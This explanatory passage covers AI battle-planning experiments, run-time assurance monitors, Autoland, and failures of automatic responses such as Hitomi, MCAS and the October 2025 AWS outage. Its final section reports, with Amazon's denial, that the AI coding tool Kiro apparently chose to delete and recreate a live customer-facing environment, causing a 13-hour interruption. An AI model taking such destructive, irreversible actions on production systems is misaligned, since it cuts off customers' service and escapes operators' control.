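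DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing weapons for a given target. A strike might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. According to Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools' rate was about 400 times as high. But some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

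The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single fix would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be right if the human crews also made many mistakes.

Software that generates plans quickly shifts work from writing plans to checking them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, and if 70% were valid, 90 would be invalid. Checking all 300 at one minute each would take an officer five hours. In practice, the tools ranked their solutions and an officer would look only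 at the top few, so the choice of plan depends heavily on the ranking, and hurried reviewers miss errors.

DASH-3, held that September, required full courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a Navy vessel adrift. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official figures. The best tool produced viable, tactically valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

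The Air Force both ran the experiment and judged the plans. Its article doesn't give the judging criteria or the number of plans. Among the tools, it reports only the winner's score, so it compares the best tool with typical human crews. Some of the winner's lead over the other tools could be luck. If six equally good tools each made 30 plans, and every plan had an 80% chance of being viable, the highest score would average about 89%. Luck on this scale cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or a typical tool with a typical crew.

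The conditions probably explain more of the gap. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training. The crews had about 20 pages of new documents, unfamiliar data and one hour. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. By contrast, the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat crews who are rushed and working outside their speciality, but it doesn't show how the tool would do against an experienced joint staff.

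Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Even if 97% of plans are sound, a batch of ten has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad plan, if errors are independent.

The Air Force has run at least two more rounds in 2026. In May, an experiment called MASH linked three tools from different companies. One identified what could be done about a target, the next matched forces to the task, and the last built courses of action. A captain recalls in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that one tasking had taken 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the team finished five or six with the tool. A chain like this can pass errors along. If each tool is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time.

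Analysis of the May data was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the crews also acted as expert evaluators and gave the developers feedback as they worked. They were therefore not independent judges. For the July round, the scenario's writers changed the rules of engagement as events unfolded, and software measured the crews' performance as they worked. But the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no viability figures, so the 97% from DASH-3 still lacks published confirmation. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy keeps public evaluations of such systems scarce.

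### Plans that leave something out

Language models look less capable in a public test of mission analysis, the step before developing courses of action, in which staff read everything available and define the problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) contains ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents. Experts listed 1,257 things that a good analysis should contain or avoid. The best of twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of these items right.

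The models included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. For example, in one crisis the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while preparing, on paper only, for regime change. A good analysis would include the point that the two must stay separate, because mixing them would support the accusation that the rescue is a pretext for invasion. Six in ten of the missed points did not appear in the analysis at all. A checker that looks for broken rules would pass a document with such omissions, because it contains no errors.

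Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test analyses written by people, so 62% could be above or below what a human staff would achieve. The experts also disagreed fairly often. Four planners who graded a sample had an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If "viable" is about as hard to judge, the DASH-3 percentages may depend a good deal on who judged.

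### What a simulator can catch

A validator such as VAL checks whether the stated rules allow each step. A simulator also calculates what the step would do. The four-step plan for replacing R is valid, but if all the instruments start at once, they may draw a surge of current that pulls the line well below 28.0 volts. A simulation that includes this surge would show the drop, and the planner could then start the instruments one at a time.

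If the simulator assumes that the spare works, a plan that relies on it will pass the simulation even when the spare is dead. In the account of the Mars drives, people looking at ground-level pictures prompted the change near the sand ripples. In DASH-3, the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added closed airfields and delays by hand. Tools that ignored the weather would have done worse only where staff had added its effects.

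Even an accurate simulator can miss rare failures. If a plan succeeds in all of 1,000 independent simulated runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 was this kind of failure, and a model checker found it by examining the possible orders of events instead of relying on chance to produce the one that caused it.

Simulating an enemy is harder still. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, point out that opponents in military simulators often follow a fixed script, so a plan can be tested against an enemy that doesn't react to it. They built an opponent that predicts where the most important units will go and moves to counter them. Its average suppression rate, their measure of how well an opponent counters a plan, was 31.8% higher than that of a rule-based opponent. The scripted test was therefore too easy, although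 a real enemy might do something that neither opponent would try.

Many headquarters cannot run such tests during an operation. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes US Army work to add simulation to command systems, which currently have no built-in way for a commander to try out courses of action as events unfold.

A fast planning tool that uses a simulator to choose among many plans will tend to overestimate the chosen plan's chance of success. Suppose the tool produces 300 equally good plans, and each of the simulator's estimates has a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 14 points better than it is, because it is the one the simulator overrates most. Running that plan in a separately built simulator would expose much of this error, provided the two simulators don't share the same mistakes.

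## Choosing and carrying out a response

The software now has a valid four-step plan for replacing regulator R with the spare. The plan may not be worth carrying out, because R may be healthy and every response has drawbacks.

### The main responses

For the satellite, the software has six main options:

| Response | On the satellite | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and watch | Keep R and check the line more closely | A real fault may get worse |
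| Switch to a spare | Replace R with the spare regulator | Observations stop briefly, and no backup remains |
| Reconfigure the controls | Raise R's setting by 0.2 volt to cancel the drop | The line runs too high if the sensors were wrong |
| Abandon the mission safely | Stop observing and move to a disposal orbit | The rest of the mission is lost |
| Enter safe mode | Turn off everything except the essentials | No work gets done until people intervene |
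| Call a person | Send an alert and wait for instructions | The answer may come too late |

*Safe mode* is a minimal operating state that keeps a machine intact while people work out what happened. A satellite can usually stay in safe mode for days, with its solar panels facing the Sun and its radio on, because it needs no power to remain in orbit. An aircraft would still have to land even if it shut down everything inessential. The nearest equivalent for a drone is to hover, but only for as long as its battery lasts.

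Reconfiguring works when a machine has more than one way to do a job. If one engine of a twin-engine aeroplane stops, the other pushes the nose to one side, and the flight controls can use the rudder to counter the turn.

Software can also try several responses in turn. It might raise R's setting, switch to the spare if the voltage stays low, and enter safe mode if the spare has also failed. It can call a person whenever there is time for an answer, although people who must take over suddenly often struggle.

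### When a response is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the cost of responding with the loss that the response would prevent. Let p be the probability that R is faulty, C the cost of switching to the spare, and L the loss that the switch would avert. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, while switching costs C whether or not R is faulty. The software should therefore switch when

p > C / L

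If the switch loses observations worth 10 and, when needed, prevents a loss of 1,000 in ruined instruments, it is worth making whenever p is above 1%. If p is 2%, 50 switches lose observations worth 500 in total, but on average one of them prevents a loss of 1,000, so all 50 are worth making even though 49 turn out to be unnecessary.

The diagnoses for the power line lead to different responses. When A reads low and B reads normal, R is faulty only if B is faulty too, which has a probability of about 0.1%, so the software should leave R alone. When both sensors read low, the odds are about 10 to 1 that R is the cause, even allowing for the shared reference circuit, so the software should switch.

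Under the same rule, an alarm alone may not justify a switch. In the imaginary fleet of satellites, 99 of 10,098 alarms (0.98%) were real. With these costs, that percentage is slightly too low to justify switching, so the software should look for more evidence first.

### What the rule leaves out

The loss of 10 from switching applies only if the software can switch back. If the relay works only once, a mistaken switch uses up the spare. If the regulator in use has a 20% chance of failing later in the mission, flying without a backup adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. The expected loss from switching is then 210 instead of 10, and the threshold for switching rises from 1% to 21%.

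The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more readings. If there is a 5% probability that R is faulty, then under the rule, the software switches at once, at a loss of 10. But if a ten-second test could settle whether R is faulty, and a faulty R would do 100 worth of damage in that time, waiting would have an expected loss of 0.05 × (100 + 10) = 5.5, which is better than 10. If the damage were 300, the expected loss from waiting would be 15.5, and the software should switch immediately.

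Someone must also estimate the loss, L, and engineers may disagree about it by a factor of ten either way. If L ranges from 100 to 10,000, the threshold ranges from 10% to 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the response works as intended, but some automatic responses have themselves caused the damage.

### Run-time assurance

A drone flying towards a wall may have no time to compare probabilities, and the software that would estimate them may be the part that has gone wrong. *Run-time assurance* uses a simple, well-tested monitor and backup that take over when a complex controller nears a limit. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex design, in the 1990s. It repeats the following steps many times a second:

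1. The complex controller produces a command, such as "continue at full speed".
2. The monitor calculates where the machine will be if it follows that command until the next check.
3. The monitor then calculates whether the backup, starting from that point, could still keep the machine within its limits.
4. If the backup could, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes control.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the machine is well inside its limits. Handing it back sooner could make control flip to and fro.

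The drone in this example flies at 20 metres a second, and its backup can brake at 4 metres a second squared after a delay of half a second. The drone covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking to a stop, so the backup must take over at least 60 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can travel 2 metres between checks, so the limit has to be 62 metres.

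The distance depends strongly on speed. At 5 metres a second, the drone needs less than 6 metres, so the monitor has to recalculate the limit as the drone slows down. A fixed limit of 60 metres would prevent the drone from landing beside a building.

With this design, no error in the complex controller can cause a collision as long as the monitor, the switch and the backup work, so engineers have much less software to certify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave. The complex controller can also be a person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that many collision-avoidance systems already supervise pilots in this way.

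The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the underlying model. If a tailwind or a worn motor reduces the drone's braking to 3 metres a second squared, a takeover at 60 metres is too late to prevent the drone from hitting the obstacle at 10 metres a second. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin causes more unnecessary takeovers.

### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control when a pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Tight turns can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot pass out, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning sound.

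*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration's VAIL Project, introduces the system to people building open-source versions. It describes a monitor that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is highly likely, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up. This one manoeuvre is enough for a fighter, which climbs very well. Slower aircraft need at least three manoeuvres, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side, and the monitor must choose between them. The F-16's system does not use machine learning.

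The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts its main purpose last. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the rules that follow from this order. The system must not pull up during a landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

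This caution is consistent with the cost rule because the harm from a false activation includes the risk that pilots will turn the system off. They may do so after many needless pull-ups, and the system then prevents no crashes. Without that risk, the rule would apparently favor acting even when a crash is fairly unlikely, since a needless pull-up does little harm compared with a crash.

Engineers reduce the conflict by making the system wait as long as possible before acting. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) recommends that a recovery use the strongest manoeuvre the aircraft allows, and that its lowest point just touch the safety buffer above the ground. If the aircraft levels out higher than that, the system acted too early, and the pilot might have recovered without help.

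The published counts of lives saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The 2023 paper on human-AI teaming gives 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. An official quoted in The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) counted 15 people. Adding three F-22 pilots to the laboratory's total would also give 15.

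Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves by the crash-avoidance software, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts only one. In the incident they agree on, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down and was descending at about 600 miles an hour. The software pulled the jet out of the dive, completing the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In one of the disputed incidents, in 2016, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered without further help. Nobody can know for certain what that pilot would have done without the alert.

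Crash records avoid this difficulty. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no crashes of this type in the more than eight years since the system was installed. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes, so this record is unlikely to be due to luck, although Popular Science reports that only about two-thirds of F-16s have the system. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

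### Drones that lose a link, an engine or a destination

Auto GCAS avoids one danger, and the pilot then resumes the mission. A cargo drone has no pilot on board, so its software may also have to decide what to do about the delivery. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) examines what this would take for medium and large drones, some weighing two tonnes or more.

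Today's drones mostly follow procedures that engineers wrote in advance. When a drone loses its radio link, it may climb or fly back to the last point where the link worked. Its operator can predict this, but nearby pilots may not know that the link is down and so cannot anticipate the manoeuvre. When a fixed-wing drone's engine fails, the software works out which landing sites are within gliding distance, given the wind. Some methods also estimate how many people are near each site, partly from mobile phone activity.

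Nagarajan and colleagues call these responses tactical because they deal with the immediate danger without changing the mission's goals. A strategic response changes the goals by cancelling a delivery, reordering deliveries or abandoning the mission. In one of their examples, a drone is carrying cargo between two regional airports when an accident closes the motorway ahead and rescue helicopters fill the airspace. The drone responds tactically by keeping clear of the helicopters, and strategically by choosing whether to continue to the destination later, divert to an alternate airport or return home.

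The acceptable last resort also depends on the mission. In a plan for drone deliveries to an offshore wind farm, the drone's two contingency responses are to return home or, if it cannot, to crash deliberately into the sea to protect workers and turbines. A drone carrying aid to a flooded region cannot use the same last resort, because there may be no known empty place to crash and the relief effort may need the drone for the next flight.

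No system that Nagarajan and colleagues reviewed combines tactical and strategic responses on board a single drone. They propose software that generates several plans, ranks them by how much of the mission each completes and how likely the drone is to survive, and carries one out. If two plans include the same deliveries, the one that keeps an extra landing site within reach ranks higher. They leave for later work the harder question of how to measure the number of deliveries an extra landing site is worth. They have not yet built or flown the system.

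A demonstration by Lockheed Martin (2025) left the strategic choice to a person. When the company simulated fuel problems on a Stalker drone, software on the ground offered the operator several new plans within seconds. After the operator picked one, the software gave the Stalker's tasks to a second drone and sent the Stalker home. The company reports that the demonstration succeeded but gives no error rates. The set-up also relies on a working radio link. Nagarajan and colleagues want drones to make such choices on board, partly because the link may fail.

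### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can land a small aircraft when the pilot no longer can. The system chooses an airport, flies there, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded use in a real emergency.

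On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically because cabin pressure had fallen below a safe level. One of these systems, Emergency Descent Mode, takes an aircraft down to thicker air and activates Autoland if it stays on for a prolonged period. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

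AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* uses radio recordings and flight data to describe the aircraft's arrival. When the aircraft was only two miles from the airport, Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft then flew a wide circle and lined up with the runway. The controller, who believed the aircraft had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. It landed safely.

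Both pilots were conscious throughout. Buffalo River Aviation said they chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not turn off some of the system's functions and keep the others. They monitored the system as it flew and were ready to take over.

The announcement was wrong because Autoland uses a fixed script written for a pilot who cannot fly. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, written when only three types of aircraft had the system, gives the wording. After an emergency descent, it explains, Autoland checks whether the pilot responds and activates if there is no input. But pilots who give no input may be unconscious, or they may be awake and letting the system fly, and "crew condition unknown" would have been accurate in either case.

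The pilots could not easily correct the message. The Air Current reports that a nearby pilot recorded one of them saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to change frequency.

The assumption that the pilot is incapacitated also affected how reliable Autoland had to be. Garmin argued that an aircraft whose crew has lost consciousness will probably crash without intervention, so even an imperfect system would save lives. Regulators generally agreed and certified Autoland to a lower standard than the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three copies of key equipment.

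That argument is much weaker when the pilots are awake. Suppose, hypothetically, that Autoland lands safely 99% of the time. If an aircraft with an unconscious crew would survive only 1% of the time, the system saves 98 flights in every 100. But if two alert pilots would land safely 99.9% of the time, handing control to Autoland makes a crash ten times as likely. The pilots on 20 December presumably had worse odds than that because of ice, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure, and they could still take over if the software failed.

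People need to know what a system cannot do to step in at the right moment. Autoland cannot break off a landing and try again, but The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement does not mention this. According to the FAA's overview, Autoland also does not avoid other aircraft, check notices of closed runways or follow a controller's instructions to change course. The supplement limits Autoland's use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA opened an investigation, and Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions.

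### Why testing is not enough

One successful landing is almost no evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%. Garmin also flight-tested the system extensively before certification, but no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates that aviation often requires.

Regulators might want 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 10 million hours. If failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of completing T hours without one is e^(−λT). To reject a rate of one in 10 million, the testers need a run of success so long that such a system would manage it only 5% of the time:

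T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 × 10,000,000 = 30 million hours

One aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years, and a hundred aircraft would need 34. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 47 million hours. The usual target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event per billion hours, and demonstrating that would take about three billion failure-free hours. The result also applies only to the version tested, in conditions like those of the test. Strictly speaking, any change to the software means starting the test again.

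Emergency functions seem to avoid this problem, because engineers can trigger them repeatedly in tests. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were representative, the same calculation gives a failure rate below about 0.18% per pull-up at 95% confidence. If pilots would otherwise hit the ground once in every 100,000 hours (another invented figure), a system that failed 0.18% of the time would fail to prevent one crash in about 56 million hours.

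But this covers only the times when the system is needed. It could also pull up at any point in a flight when nothing is wrong, perhaps into another aircraft. If each of the 103 flights lasted two hours and none had an unwanted pull-up, the tests would show only that such errors occur less than about once every 70 flight hours.

Engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence. They analyse how each part could fail, add independent copies of critical parts, and verify software with model checkers or mathematical proofs when it is small enough. Run-time assurance helps because its monitor and backup can be small enough to verify this way, even when the main controller is a neural network. Even if the monitor's code is proved correct, its stored map of the ground may be out of date.

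## When the automatic response causes the damage

An automatic response can damage a system that was working well. Suppose a satellite's voltage sensor sticks at 27.8 volts while the power line is at a healthy 28.0. The fault is harmless until the software raises the regulator's setting by 0.2 volt to cancel the apparent drop. The sensor still reads 27.8, so the software raises the setting again. At one correction every ten seconds, the line reaches 29.2 volts within a minute, and the instruments receive too much voltage.

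The software could have checked sensor B, which would have read 28.2 volts after the first correction. It could also have detected that A's reading had not changed, which suggests that either A is faulty or R is not responding. Either check would have stopped the corrections. Real systems have lacked such checks, and their own responses have destroyed or disabled them with no attacker involved.

### Hitomi

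Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016, and it broke up 38 days later. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the accident from telemetry and simulations.

Hitomi used gyroscopes and a star tracker to work out which way it was pointing. The gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and the software added up these rates to get a direction. Any constant error in the rate, called bias, also adds up, so an error of 0.01 degree a second becomes 0.1 degree after ten seconds. The star tracker, a camera that finds direction from the stars, gave slower readings without this problem. The software compared the two to estimate the gyroscopes' bias, then subtracted it.

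After each turn towards a new target, the software restarted this estimate with a setting that made it react strongly to the first star readings. This let observations begin sooner, but the bias estimate was briefly much too high until further readings corrected it. On 26 March, the star tracker found its stars at about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time and lost them almost at once, so the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour instead of the true figure of about 0.3.

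The satellite was not rotating, but the software subtracted 21.7 from a reading close to zero and calculated that the satellite was turning at more than 21 degrees an hour. To stop this, it changed the speed of the reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn the satellite. That started a real rotation of about 22 degrees an hour in the opposite direction, which the software calculated as zero.

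The star tracker was working again by about 4:14. By then, the software's estimate of the satellite's direction had been drifting at 21.7 degrees per hour for about 4 minutes, so it was wrong by about 1.4 degrees. JAXA had configured the software to ignore star tracker readings that differed from its estimate by more than 1 degree, because they sometimes contain noise. The software therefore rejected every correct reading from then on. If the star tracker had recovered about a minute and a half sooner, the software would probably have accepted its readings and corrected the error.

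As Hitomi turned, its solar panels moved away from the Sun. The software checked whether they faced the Sun, but it used the same wrong estimate of direction. The designers had left Hitomi's sun sensor out of this check because they feared it would trigger safe mode unnecessarily. The sensor measured angles accurately only within 20 degrees, and normal observations could take the satellite 30 degrees from the Sun. They had also considered an automatic alarm for when the software stopped using star readings, but decided that people on the ground could watch for this. JAXA found that nobody had properly passed on the instructions for this monitoring. Stations in Spain and Australia received telemetry showing the wrong direction during three passes that morning, and the ground team took no special action.

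Hitomi normally slowed its reaction wheels with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. This method relied on the software having the satellite's correct orientation, so it failed too, and the wheels kept accumulating momentum. At the last contact, they held 112 units, and the limit was 120. When they passed the limit, the software classified the wheels as not controlling the satellite properly and switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

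The thruster settings had been wrong for 27 days. On 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long boom, operators uploaded new settings to account for the change in its mass distribution. An operator at a support company had copied numbers from one program into another without removing the minus signs from some of them. The operator was doing this task for the first time, and the programs had no manual. A colleague asked for a simulation but did not make clear that the new settings needed checking, and JAXA sent them without noticing that nobody had checked them.

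With these settings, the thrusters increased the rotation they were supposed to stop. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, roughly 25,000 times Hitomi's initial rate of rotation. The agency estimates that the satellite broke up about half an hour after entering safe mode.

A simulator run in February would probably have caught the wrong settings. A sun sensor with a wider view could have kept the satellite from using them. In JAXA's example of a better design, such a sensor triggers an earlier safe mode that keeps using the reaction wheels, switches to the backup control system and resets the bias estimate. JAXA also recommends that satellites not reject star readings for long periods and that they check their direction using measured power or sunlight.

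Hitomi's designers had wanted to avoid interrupting observations, much as the designers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, wanted to avoid needless pull-ups. But an F-16 usually has a pilot who can act when the software doesn't, whereas Hitomi's main control station could communicate with the satellite only five times a day.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

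On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The sensor had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS treated a normal climb as dangerously steep and pushed the nose down. The pilots used switches on the control column to move the stabiliser back, but each time they stopped, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again, more than 20 times in all. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

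Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the official Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors, one of which was MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Boeing had also wrongly assumed, following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, that the pilots would respond within three seconds. One activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, so a response after three seconds would limit the movement to about 0.8 degrees. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that the Lion Air crew took longer and that Boeing had not examined the effect of repeated false activations. Boeing had classed such a malfunction as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less protection.

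A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. This shows that pilots could stop MCAS, but the next crew faced several warnings at once and did not identify the cause.

Soon after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. MCAS was using the left sensor. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down, and they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored power to the motor, which also let MCAS use it again. FlightGlobal reports that a fourth MCAS activation then put the aircraft into its final dive. All 157 people on board died.

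The investigators disagree about two parts of this accident, but neither dispute changes how MCAS responded to the false reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and it complains that Ethiopia's final report left out the NTSB's evidence for this. It also calls the report's criticism of the documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

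An airliner cannot climb with its wings at 74.5 degrees to the air, so software could have rejected the Ethiopian reading without a second sensor. The Lion Air error was smaller and harder to rule out that way, but comparing the two sensors would have exposed both errors. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares them. Flightradar24 reports that it turns on only if the sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

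When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. MCAS can then stay off, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Hitomi's software couldn't stay off, because the satellite always needed some way to control its direction.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service that much of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), depends on. The disruption began in the Northern Virginia region and lasted, in different forms, until 2:20 p.m. the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates the service's address records.

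Computers find a service by looking up its name in a directory called DNS, which returns the numerical addresses of the machines to contact. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails.

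Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan in use. After finishing, it deleted plans that were much older than its own. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. With invented plan numbers, events went like this:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then gets held up | Not involved yet | 9 |
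| Still held up | Applies plan 50 | 50 |
| Applies plan 10 without checking again | Begins deleting old plans | 10 |
| Finished | Deletes plan 10 | None |

The slow Enactor relied on a check that had been correct when made but was now out of date. The fast one deleted a plan that should no longer have been in use. Together, these actions left DynamoDB's main address record empty. The Enactors could not repair the record because the missing plan left the system in a state that blocked further updates. Engineers found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

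This fixed DynamoDB, but other automatic processes prolonged the outage. The software that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a temporary claim, called a lease, on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the software tried to renew them all at once, the work took so long that renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the software, which cleared the queues.

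New servers then started faster than the network could receive their settings. Software that checks the health of load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, tested some of these servers too early and found them unreachable. It removed healthy equipment from service, returned it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of use. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off that response and brought the healthy equipment back.

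Redshift, a data analysis service, had a similar problem. Its software tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired but could not start the replacements, so some customers' databases were stuck halfway through the repair. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

AWS had designed its support website to bypass a system that looks up customers' accounts if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, so the website did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users.

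An Enactor could prevent the original error by comparing plan numbers again and writing the record in a single step that no other Enactor can interrupt. The clean-up could also skip any plan still in use. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the timing error and added protections against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

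### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both this account and Amazon's replies.

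Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

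The Financial Times' sources say that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. They also describe another outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

Amazon has not published a technical account of the December outage comparable to its report on the October one, so it is unclear what problem Kiro was working on or what it had concluded about the system. The two accounts of the December outage are still mostly compatible, because the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and, if the sources are right, Kiro chose to do so. Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible way to repair a test system, but when customers depend on the system, they lose the service until it is rebuilt.

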